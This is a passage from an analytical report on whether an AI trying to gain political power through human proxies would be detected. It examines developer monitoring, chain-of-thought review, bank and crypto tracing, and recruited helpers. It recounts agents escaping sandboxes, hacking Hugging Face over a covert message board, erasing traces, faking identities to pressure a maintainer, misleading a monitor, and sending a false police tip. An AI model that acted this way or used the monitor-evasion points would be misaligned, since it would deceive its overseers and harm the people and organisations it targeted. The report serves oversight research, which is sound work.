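A week after the first study, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June. Over 10,000 of them carried a tag beginning with "oai", and the data the agents requested matched a question in a public test of web research. One request was a crude, unsuccessful hacking attempt. The researchers told the department about it on 25 September, 100 days later.

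Even with this much data, they could not explain some of the requests without seeing the agents' reasoning. They also found attempts to break into Canada's national archive but could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists two further cases from October as "Model and operator unknown". In these later cases, people found and read the records the agents left but could not establish whose agents they were.

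Agents can also make the record less complete. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports that the forensics company Asymmetric Security found that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from 55 websites. The company also found that the agents' methods had erased traces of their activity, so public information alone could not show whether they had reached anything sensitive. Its co-founder Pippa Thompson thought the agents might have been deliberately hiding their activity. OpenAI replied that much of the activity was routine research using public information.

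A private log can go unread for as long as a public one. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's security staff opened the email the next afternoon. The prime minister's office did not hear of the email until nine days after OpenAI sent it.

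The company with the best records therefore took up to 54 days to find the intrusion and another 29 days to report it. A break-in is fairly easy to define and search for. It would presumably take longer to find a bid for power made through polite letters about ministry appointments.

### What people can leave unrecorded

Human plotters leave more records than they may realise. The phones the officers leave in their cars still connect to the network if they are switched on, so the phone company may have a record of eleven phones arriving at the same spot in the woods every Sunday. Roadside cameras may have photographed the cars' number plates, and one of the officials probably paid for petrol by card.

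An investigator could use these records to work out who met, where and how often, but not what anyone said. To learn that, the investigator would need a participant to talk, or a plotter to have carelessly put things in writing, as happened in Brazil.

An AI therefore probably would not leave more records than a group of people with phones, cars and bank cards. Its disadvantage is that it has no unrecorded way to communicate. The officers can arrange the routine parts of a plot by email and discuss the incriminating parts on a walk in the woods, but an AI has to send everything it says through a machine. Its helpers can meet in private, so the retired official could make his case to the deputy minister over lunch, but the AI would first have to tell him what to say.

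How much this hurts the AI depends on whether it has to say those sentences. It would have to say them to recruit an army commander, but not to get a box delivered or a reorganisation drafted. In those cases, its aim might appear only in its own reasoning and notes, which could expose it if the model is hosted by a provider that keeps the logs and has people reading them. If the AI runs an open-weight model on a server it controls, investigators may have little more to go on than the student's email about the box.

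## Would the developer notice what its own AI was doing?

The developer can see more of an AI agent's work than anyone else, so it should be the most likely to catch an AI's bid for power early. A bank sees only a front company's payments, and a student it emails sees only that message, but the developer, which runs the model, may see every instruction the agent receives, every action it takes and much of its reasoning.

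### How developers watch their models

Developers monitor their AIs in several ways. Programs called classifiers check requests and answers for forbidden uses, such as hacking. Others check an agent's actions before it carries them out. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, a customer can have a second AI model review any action that needs special permission, and either block it or ask the customer to confirm it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

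Developers can also read some of a model's reasoning. Most current agents write it out as they work, in a text called the chain of thought. OpenAI has software that searches this text for signs of deception, sabotage or data theft. However, models do not always write down everything that affects their decisions.

Ordinary security tools monitor the computers themselves and raise an alert when one behaves strangely. If the suspicious activity comes from a customer, staff can investigate the account, look for similar ones and close them. Somebody still has to decide how seriously to take each warning.

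Nobody watches human conspirators this closely. Police with a wiretap hear only what a plotter tells somebody else. To put the senior officer at the hunting lodge in the AI's position, his opponents would have to own the lodge, film everything he did there, make him write down most of his thoughts, and read them before he could act.

Developers can also investigate an AI by putting it back in an earlier situation to see whether it acts the same way, which no detective can do with a suspect. After Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic returned the models to particular moments in those tests, changed the evidence in front of them and let them continue. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, kept attacking even when the researchers made it clearer that the target was real, and stopped only when they made it unmistakable.

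### Hugging Face, from the first message to the last alert

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented test of whether this monitoring works. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed set of computers meant to keep them off the internet. They could still fetch software from an internal package server, and agents had discovered during earlier training that they could leave one another messages through it.

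The agents were trying to cheat on the test, not to gain power, and many of them had tasks that may have been impossible (198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model). But they worked together for weeks, without permission, on OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI later published a technical report that lets us compare what the agents did with what people noticed.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed, and what they did |
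|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first message asking other agents for help | OpenAI reports no reaction |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through a flaw in the package server | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents going online without permission |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator rights on the server and scanned the network | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that it need not stop |
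| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy use made the server fail | After a second alert, staff found the break-in, took the server offline and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarted the tests; agents got online again and built a new message board | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
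| 19 July | Agents took over parts of OpenAI's research computers | A security tool raised an alert; staff began to stop the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Staff searched files that the agents had stored on an outside account | They found Hugging Face credentials and linked the two cases |

OpenAI therefore took 69 days from the agents' first message to discover that they had probably attacked another company. Its staff had noticed much earlier that something was wrong. Every warning in the table came from staff or security software, and none came from another agent.

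On 27 June, the on-call staff already knew which test the agents belonged to, and that the agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. They had detected the activity and attributed it correctly, but had not recognised how serious it was.

Hugging Face had the opposite problem, because it knew it was under attack but apparently not who was behind it. For several days, each company knew only part of what had happened. On 17 July, OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had harmed it. On 20 July, Hugging Face told OpenAI that it had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

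During the five and a half hours on 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. These included credentials for the security tool that had just raised the alarm.

### Missing, unread and misjudged

A developer may fail to notice something because it has no record, because nobody reads the record, or because somebody reads it and draws the wrong conclusion. All three happened at OpenAI, but some mattered more than others.

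Missing records were the smallest problem. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examined the agents' transcripts in August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that most of the transcripts lacked a small amount of activity, often because a computer had reset. OpenAI still had nearly everything the agents had written.

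Much of the agents' reasoning was incriminating. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", wrote one agent when it found the others. Wijk and colleagues conclude from the reasoning that the agents knew the attack was unethical and outside their task. At the time, OpenAI had software that could have read this reasoning, but used it mainly on agents that help its own programmers and much less on research tests. The company estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

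Better logs would have been useful, but they would not have changed the advice on 27 June, because the staff who gave it had the main facts. People at OpenAI had seen the message board more than six weeks before the break-in. But after the second alert, on 5 July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI rebuilt the server and restarted the tests, and agents were back on the internet less than two days after the new server went live.

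OpenAI has since changed its rules so that its most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff now need a reason to let an activity continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop the test. Under the new rule they would probably have had to stop it, because the June alert was accurate. The rule will be harder to follow if the monitors raise many false alarms, because each one could interrupt expensive research.

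### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI replies that these tests were unlike the products it sells. It had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. The agents also lacked the instructions and action reviews that customers' agents can have. When OpenAI later ran its review system on records of the incident, the system flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. In another experiment, giving models the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

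This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks a customer's agent would have got as far. But it comes from OpenAI's own early experiments, in which the company looked for an attack it already understood.

The developer's own research computers are also a weak spot. The model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Developers have their most capable models before customers do, and researchers sometimes run them with fewer safeguards. An AI that wanted power might therefore have its best opportunity while the developer was watching it less closely than it watches customers' agents.

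The review system would help less with the ministry campaign. It checks actions that need special permission, such as changing protected files, and the consultancy's agent already has permission to send email.

### Working out afterwards what happened

The records were much more useful once people knew there was something to investigate. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had joined the attack, and they identified the agent that had given out hundreds of the assignments. They estimate that their data covered just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

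Brazil's police needed almost two years and a cooperating witness to piece together the plot to keep Bolsonaro in power. If investigators know that an AI is the suspect and its developer has kept the records, they can probably reconstruct the AI's campaign far faster and in more detail than they could a human plot.

The outside investigators, however, looked almost entirely at the week of the attack, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its response. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove confidential information from what they published, although they say they noted anything important that it removed. They estimate that agents had altered small parts of at least 7 per cent of the transcripts, but OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use.

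The investigators also needed AI to help them read so much material. They used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. About 5 per cent of the attackers had been agents running the same model. Wijk and colleagues caught it making mistakes and worried that it described the other agents too charitably. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

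### Anthropic's late discoveries

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts from its records of hacking tests. On 30 July, it announced that it had found three cases in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems. In each case, Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected.

The search had missed a batch of transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while preparing material for METR, and found another break-in from January. The test runs in these cases involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so the AI had finished about seven months before anyone at the company knew what it had done.

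Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2 per cent. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 77 working years, so Anthropic had Claude review them. Claude found the same four cases and no others that were as serious.

The company also checked which of its monitors would have caught the three cases from July. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught them. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the case that worried Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor had treated this as true. A monitor reading the ministry agent's reasoning could make a similar mistake if the agent described its work as improving energy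 policy for a client.

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added some milder cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effects.

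One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it filled in the form as if it might have information about one of the killings. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

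Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a TechCrunch report that the company took more than two months to discover the tip. Until then, it sat in the police website's records without anyone knowing that an AI had written it.

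Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations while it strengthened its monitoring and safeguards, according to 24matins' *Anthropic : des agents IA contournent des protections et sèment le trouble* (2026). This was sensible, but a company that sells agents to do office work cannot keep all of them off the web.

### Caught within three days

Britain's AI Security Institute did better with the agent that invented online identities to push malicious code into an open-source project. The institute did not develop the models, but it ran them on its own systems and could watch them much as a developer would. The institute's *Incident Report* dates the unsanctioned activity to between 25 and 28 July 2026. A security alert went off on the morning of the 28th. Staff began reviewing the agent's work within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped every run and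 isolated the machines.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs.

Data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, set off the alert. By then the agent had researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities to put pressure on one of them, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless when somebody challenged it, all without triggering an alarm. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran, and general security software detected the unusual traffic afterwards.

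The same is true of the alerts at OpenAI. They followed a network scan, a failed server and some strange requests to an internal system, all signs of abnormal computer activity. Deceiving the maintainer was the part of these incidents most like a proxy campaign, and an agent that had done it over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

### Spies who used Claude

Developers have had some success against people who misuse their models and take care to hide it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions.

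The spies had divided the operation into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude it was working for a security firm. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. It spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation, closing accounts as it found them and warning the organisations affected. A few of the break-ins had already succeeded. Anthropic did not say when the operation began, so outsiders cannot calculate how long it took to detect.

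This was a human plot, and using a hosted model helped to expose it. It is also good evidence that a developer can sometimes detect a plan that somebody has split into innocent-looking tasks. But these tasks still involved scanning other people's networks and collecting their passwords, which a security team can recognize as an attack when it views them together. Security teams have less practice recognizing a plot carried out through job recommendations.

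In the other cases, discovering the AI's action took from three days at the AI Security Institute to about seven months at Anthropic. Even seven months is less than the 12 months a typical workplace fraud lasts before anyone catches it. A developer that caught the ministry campaign after seven months would have five left to stop it. However, Anthropic found the January break-in only because other incidents had led it to search old transcripts for signs of internet access. That search would not single out the ministry agent, because it is supposed to use the internet.

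### A year of ordinary letters

Suppose the ministry agent writes 2,000 letters over the year, including a friendly one to the retired official. Each letter would look innocent on its own, and only the combination would reveal the plot, as with the email trick that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

A monitor sensitive enough to flag one of these letters would also flag many innocent ones. If a developer handled 100 million conversations a day and its monitor wrongly flagged only one in 10,000, staff would face 10,000 false alarms daily. They would have to pick out the letter to the retired official from messages by lobbyists, recruiters and people applying for planning permission.

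Monitoring whole sequences of activity should work better than judging conversations separately. OpenAI's expanded monitors now do this for training, tests and coding work inside the company. Customers' agents are harder to monitor this way because the developer's logs may go back only thirty days, and the developer doesn't know what the customer asked for unless the request appears in the conversation. If an agent divided its work between models from different companies, each company would see only part of the pattern.

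The developer's best chance of noticing is probably to read the AI's written reasoning. If the ministry agent writes there that it wants control of the licences, that sentence could reveal an aim that isn't apparent from the 2,000 letters. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were about this candid. In the Mythos 5 case, though, the reasoning misled a monitor that took it at face value.

### Models beyond the developer's reach

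None of this monitoring covers an open-weight model on a server that the AI controls. If the AI used the model through a provider, the provider could do some of the monitoring.

The developer would be equally unable to see what a stolen copy of a hosted model was doing, although it might notice the theft. A large model's files take up a lot of space, and moving them out of the company would create the sort of unusual traffic that alerted the AI Security Institute. The Hugging Face case is less reassuring, because OpenAI's agents kept credentials and attack files in an outside account from 9 to 13 July, and OpenAI discovered this only after the alert on 19 July.

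The developer's protection also depends on its leaders not being part of the plot. If they are honest and discover that a copy of the model is missing, they can shut down the original, warn the authorities and describe how the model tends to behave. But they could not say which front company the copy was working through.

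## Can the money be followed back to the AI?

A developer may not be able to see what an AI does on its own server, but the AI still has to pay people. In the ministry story, the consultants send invoices and the retired official expects a monthly fee. The AI cannot hand them cash. It also cannot open a bank account in its own name because, as JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out, no legal system recognises it as a person. It must therefore use an account opened by a person or company, or pay in cryptocurrency, which usually leaves a record on a public ledger. This is why some people expect payments to reveal an AI's involvement.

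### From a payment to an investigation

If the front company applies for a bank account, the bank has to identify its customer. It asks for registration papers, the names of the people who own or control the company, proof of their identity, and a description of the business. The bank therefore has at least one person's name on file from the first day, although that person may never have heard of the AI agent.

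Once the account is open, software compares each payment with what the bank expects from that kind of customer. Large fees paid by a company with no income may set off an alert. An employee then looks for an innocent explanation. If she finds none, the bank reports the payment to the country's financial intelligence unit, a government office that collects these reports. Analysts there compare the report with others and with any police or tax records they can access. If they suspect a crime, they pass the case to investigators, who can ask a court for the account's full history and question the person whose name is on it.

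This can work well against corruption. Europol, the European Union's police agency, says such a report often leads to a criminal corruption investigation, according to the financial crime news service AML Intelligence. Investigators follow the money through networks of companies, sometimes to senior officials who own more than they could afford on their lawful earnings.

The clerk in the ministry story reported the front company for suspected tax evasion, so the people who read her report will probably look for tax evasion. They may find that the company has paid its taxes and close the file. The other steps can fail too. If the software, the clerk, the analysts and the investigators each had a 70 per cent chance of handling a suspicious payment correctly, only about 24 per cent of such payments would be handled correctly at all four steps.

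It is hard to say how many real reports do, because European countries have counted them differently. Some financial intelligence units record all related reports as one case, while others count only the report that opened the case. Some countries also include reports that involve no payment, such as one about a suspicious request to open an account.

### Why recovery rates are so low

The figures for recovered money are clearer, and they look very low. *New Europol report shines light on multi-billion euro underground criminal economy* (2023) gives Europol's estimate that EU authorities capture less than 2 per cent of what organised crime earns in a year. An older Europol survey, quoted in Statewatch's *EU*, found that between 2010 and 2014 authorities provisionally seized or froze 2.2 per cent of estimated criminal proceeds, but finally confiscated only 1.1 per cent.

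Investigators can detect a scheme without recovering its money, so a 2 per cent recovery rate does not mean that 98 per cent of criminal payments go unnoticed. Suppose 100 schemes earn $1 million each. Investigators discover 40 of them, but in 30 of those cases the money has already been spent or has left the country. In the other ten, they recover a fifth of it. They have then detected 40 per cent of the schemes and recovered 2 per cent of the money. A single seizure from a very large scheme could also raise the recovery rate while most other schemes stayed hidden.

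Recovering the money matters even less in the ministry campaign, where the AI uses it to pay consultants. They will have spent it by the time anyone investigates. Even if the government recovers none of it, it could still learn from the payments who hired them.

### Following cryptocurrency

A cryptocurrency wallet is the main exception to the rule that an AI needs somebody else's account. Whoever holds a wallet's secret key controls the money in it, and software can hold a key. But most cryptocurrencies are recorded on a public blockchain, a shared ledger where anyone can see which address sent money, which received it, how much and when, though the ledger does not show names.

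Suppose the front company uses cryptocurrency to pay the student who delivered the box, and he later shows the payment to the police. They can look up the address that sent it, list that address's other payments, and trace where its funds came from. Software helps them guess which addresses belong to the same owner. The trail may reach an exchange, a company that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money. If the exchange has checked its customer's identity, the police can ask for a name, and from there the work resembles a bank investigation.

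Investigators can also follow the money forwards from the front company's address. Starting with the student, they might find the addresses of forty other helpers, which would be nearly impossible if someone had paid them all in cash.

The weak point in tracing the money is connecting an address to a name. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, tracks the adoption of the Travel Rule, which requires exchanges and similar firms to collect information about the sender and recipient of a transfer and pass it on. Of the 109 jurisdictions that answered its survey, 91 had passed a law to apply the rule, but 55 of those had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action over it (FATF, 2026).

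The rule also does not help when money passes directly between two private wallets, because no regulated firm is involved. Nobody has a duty to report suspicious transfers of this kind, which FATF calls a "structural gap". The transfers usually remain visible on the ledger, but somebody needs a reason to look at them.

Investigators can trace money through a large laundering operation and work out where some of it came from, but they may not do so until years after the laundering began. In one case FATF describes, the authorities found that a Cambodian financial group had laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, and attributed at least $37 million of that to North Korean cyber thefts.

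Investigators may trace the money through the ledger all the way to a wallet and still not know whether a person or an AI controls it, since a payment looks the same either way. To find out, they would need other evidence, such as the agent's transcripts or the wallet's key on its server.

### North Korea's remote workers

The closest human equivalent to an AI earning and moving money at a distance is probably North Korea's use of remote IT workers. The country has sent thousands of skilled workers abroad to get jobs, many with American companies, under false, stolen or borrowed identities. The money goes to a government under international sanctions. Like an AI, these workers cannot turn up at the office, and they need somebody in the United States to receive their work computers and help them get paid.

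For at least 309 American companies, that person was Christina Chapman of Litchfield Park, Arizona. *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (IRS, 2025) describes how she kept the companies' laptops at her home so that the work seemed to be done in the United States. She sent another 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. The scheme used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million. Chapman pleaded guilty in February 2025, and a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison that July.

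The scheme ran from 2020 to 2023, according to Michigan Public's *Arizona woman to serve 8 years for identity theft scheme* (2025). That is about three times as long as the ministry campaign. In October 2023, agents searched Chapman's home and seized more than 90 laptops. She had attached notes showing which company and identity each laptop belonged to.

The IRS, the American tax authority, does not explain what first led investigators to Chapman. Much of the income was recorded for tax purposes under the names of real people who had not earned it, so one of them may have complained, but that is a guess. The scheme ran for years even though the payments were recorded. Each employer saw only wages going to somebody it believed was an employee. Chapman's banks were better placed to notice, because wages for the North Korean workers arrived in her accounts by direct deposit.

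Once investigators had found Chapman, though, they could count the employers and the identities, and tie the money to North Korea. Shortly before the sentencing, Gerut (2025) reported her claim that she had helped unwittingly. Even if a helper does not know whom she is working for, the labels she puts on laptops can be very useful to the police.

The case also shows that recovery rates are a poor measure of detection. The court ordered Chapman to forfeit $284,555.92 and pay a judgment of $176,850. Together, these come to 2.7 per cent of the $17.1 million in wages, although the authorities had uncovered the scheme in great detail.

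The money in this case went to the remote workers, whereas the AI in the ministry story pays people and so needs a source of money. If it stole from the consultancy, an accountant might notice the loss, as in any other workplace fraud. It could instead earn money by working remotely. Suppose the three consultants cost $40,000 each, the retired official receives $3,000 a month and everything else comes to $4,000. The campaign would then cost $160,000 for the year. Chapman's North Koreans brought in an average of about $55,000 from each employer, so three such jobs would cover it. For any job that came with a laptop, the AI would probably need someone like Chapman, who might be easier to find than anyone it hired at the ministry.

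### Agents with permission to pay

Companies are now building ways for AI agents to pay for things openly. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund staff note (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), describes adoption as early and limited, with people usually still approving the final purchase. The note adds that identity checks are designed for a human user who explicitly approves each payment. If an agent pays under a general instruction, a bank has to establish whose agent it is and what that person wanted it to do.

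Four major technical standards for payments by AI agents appeared within about a year, according to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026). One of them, x402, lets an online service ask for payment during an ordinary web request, so an agent can pay automatically. The standards could make it normal for a payment to carry information about the software that sent it, although catching criminals is not their main purpose.

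Banks and card companies want to add "know your agent" checks to the ones they already make on customers. Zhuoqun Bian, president of the Chinese company Ant Digital Technologies, summed up the questions as "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" In September 2026, a sister company, Ant International, announced that it was working with Mastercard and Visa on a shared way to recognise trusted agents (Gordon, 2026, *Know your agent*). Visa and Mastercard have also released their own products for managing the risks of agents (Adams, 2026, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*). But in late November, Visa, Kinexys by J.P. Morgan and others were still running pilots (Daly, 2026, *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*).

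If these checks become common, they could make attribution much easier. A payment to the retired official might arrive with a record that the consultancy's agent had sent it, so an investigator could identify the agent without first investigating the front company. This assumes the agent pays through a system that identifies it. If it used the front company's ordinary account instead, the transfer would look as if the company's bookkeeper had made it.

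Identifying the agent also wouldn't show whether anyone had told it to pay. A bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what its owner authorised. Bankers discussed this problem in relation to shopping in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). If the consultancy has given its agent a budget for outside research, three consultants' fees would look like research spending to the bank, and perhaps to the consultancy.

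### What is really happening on RentAHuman

The ministry's student found his errand through an online marketplace. One such marketplace, RentAHuman, launched in February 2026 and advertises itself as a place where AI agents hire people. The company claims more than 787,000 profiles and says it holds payments in escrow until the work is done. It says on its Y Combinator page that it is using the marketplace in experiments such as a laundromat managed by AI.

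The number of people offering to work is a poor guide to how many an AI has hired. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected every public listing on one day in February. They found 303, while the homepage advertised 12,049 "total bounties". The 303 listings offered exactly 12,049 places for workers, so that figure was probably the number of places. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no filled places.

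Some of the listings seem to come from software. Mehta and Deshkumar traced 99 of the 303 to channels meant for programs, but people can use those channels too. The site labelled the posters of all 99 "human", so a worker had no reliable way to tell who was hiring.

A later study, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), found more listings that were at least labelled as coming from an agent or bot. It examined 779 tasks collected in May, nearly all from RentAHuman. Of these, 676 were labelled as coming from humans and 72 from agents or bots, though the 72 appeared under only 20 displayed names. More than half of the 779 tasks had already been cancelled.

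Neither study recorded an AI paying anyone. One of the February researchers followed an Instagram page for a listed task, sent in a screenshot and received nothing. Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, spent two days looking for work on the site and also earned nothing, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic, and when he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. The first tasks on the site included being photographed with a sign saying that an AI had paid for it, and heise online's *Rent a human* suggests that some of the sillier requests exist to generate hype.

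AI agents may well have paid people through the site, but the public evidence for a market in requests is much stronger than the evidence for a workforce directed by AI. The content of the requests is more relevant to the visibility claim. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37 per cent called for a photograph as proof, 27 per cent for a video and 31 per cent for evidence of the worker's identity. An AI cannot go to the front desk to see whether the box has arrived, so it might ask the student for a picture of it. The student would then have both a payment and a dated photograph of the ministry's lobby to show anyone who asked.

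### When the payments look ordinary

The main objection is that a payment can be fully recorded without looking suspicious. The consultants in the ministry story do real work, send accurate invoices and pay tax on what they earn. The retired official gives advice for a fee, as many retired officials do. The online group's members want leaflets about electricity bills anyway, and a donation would pay for them. A bank could have the right names and amounts for all these payments and still have no reason to report them.

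The clerk became suspicious because the front company had no customers. If the consultancy had paid the same people from its own account, the payments would have looked like its usual spending on advice. She could not have told from the amounts or the recipients that the payments served a plan to control the ministry.

Investigators often uncover money laundering because of an earlier crime, as Geoffrey Cain, a writer on technology and security, pointed out in *Europol*, an article from OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists. Chapman's scheme relied on stolen identities and on deceiving employers, so investigators could find a crime apart from the movement of the money. The ministry campaign might involve no obvious crime until very late, depending on the country's lobbying laws and where the AI got its money.

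The money can still help expose a plot. Banks look more closely at the accounts of senior officials, and in many countries that includes people who have recently left office. Some countries also require lobbyists to disclose their clients, so a reporter who wondered about the retired official's advice might be able to find out who was paying for it. Once somebody suspects a plot, the payments become far more informative, because a list of everyone the front company had paid would connect the reorganisation plan to the job recommendations, which no single recipient could do.

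The payments would help less in identifying who or what directed the bid. If they led to the consultancy, its staff would truthfully deny knowing about them, and investigators would probably suspect that one of the staff was lying. If the provider had not yet deleted the agent's logs, they could clear the staff.

### A plot that pays for itself

The officers at the hunting lodge need much less money than the AI does. They already have salaries and cars, and they do most of the work themselves because they expect to share the power. If eleven plotters each give five hours a week for a year, they contribute 2,860 hours of unpaid labour. Buying that much help from strangers at $50 an hour would cost an AI $143,000. It could persuade some people to work for nothing, like most of the online group, but it could not rely on old friends or promise anyone a seat in its cabinet.

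If the members paid for the plot from their own savings, a bank would have even less to notice. An officer who buys petrol and lunch for his guests every Sunday appears to be spending money on a hobby. The building contractor's cash is riskier because his bank may ask why he keeps withdrawing it, and his accountant may want receipts.

Nobody seems to have measured how often money exposes self-funded plots compared with plots that hire strangers, so this is a judgement about what probably happens. It fits the terrorism data of Jensen and colleagues, where tips from banks made up only 0.2 per cent of discoveries. Banks should account for a larger share when an AI has to pay its helpers. But even if their share were 4 per cent, twenty times as large as in the terrorism data, the other 96 per cent of discovered proxy campaigns would have come to light in some other way.

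## Does having no body make an AI easier or harder to catch?

The officers at the hunting lodge can do things in person that the AI in the ministry story cannot. They can take the deputy minister for a walk and judge from his manner whether he will keep quiet, check at the front desk whether the box arrived, and stand in the doorway with soldiers if the minister refuses to leave. An AI has to find a person to do each of these things, and police can watch, arrest and question that person.

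An AI has no body, so police cannot follow it home, search its pockets, interrogate it or offer it a shorter sentence for informing on its accomplices. If they find the computer it runs on, they can seize it and copy the files, which may be more useful than a confession. Until then, arresting a human helper may give them only the name of an online account.

Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe is the best available test of how much having no body matters. Its directors stay in Russia and send orders to strangers by phone, so European police can't arrest them much more easily than they could arrest an AI.

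### Odd jobs on Telegram

European governments have expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. According to figures from the intelligence firm Dragonfly, Russian officers carried out 64 per cent of Russian-linked incidents in Europe before 2022, but fewer than one in ten since 2024 (Cole, 2026, *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*). Russia now hires local people for much of the work, though it denies any involvement.

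In *Inside Russia's Secret Campaign of Sabotage in Europe* (The New Yorker, 2026), the journalist Joshua Yaffa describes how recruiters find people to carry out the sabotage. They post vague offers of odd jobs in Telegram groups, usually Russian-speaking ones, and promise to pay in cryptocurrency. Some recruits in Poland began by putting up anti-NATO stickers. Later they placed cameras along railway lines, and their handler offered $10,000 to anyone who could derail a train.

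The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) found the same pattern among 172 people involved in such operations. Pay often started very low and rose as the tasks became more serious. Money motivated nearly all of the recruits, and about 95 per cent had no formal link to Russian intelligence.

Recruits often did not know who they were working for. Three young men set fire to a London warehouse in March 2024 without knowing that their client was Russia, according to *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026). Dylan Earl, who led the group, did know. ICCT counts him among 26 people with clear pro-Kremlin views, all but one of whom knew they were acting for Russian intelligence.

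Recruiters cannot be sure whom they are hiring either. In July 2024, journalists answered one of these advertisements as Valeri Ivanov, an Estonian land surveyor they had invented. OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024) describes how the recruiter asked for proof of identity, received a fake document, and then discussed which targets Ivanov might attack and what he would earn. An AI could check an applicant's papers more carefully, but an undercover police officer with convincing papers might still get the job.

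### What the handler could not see

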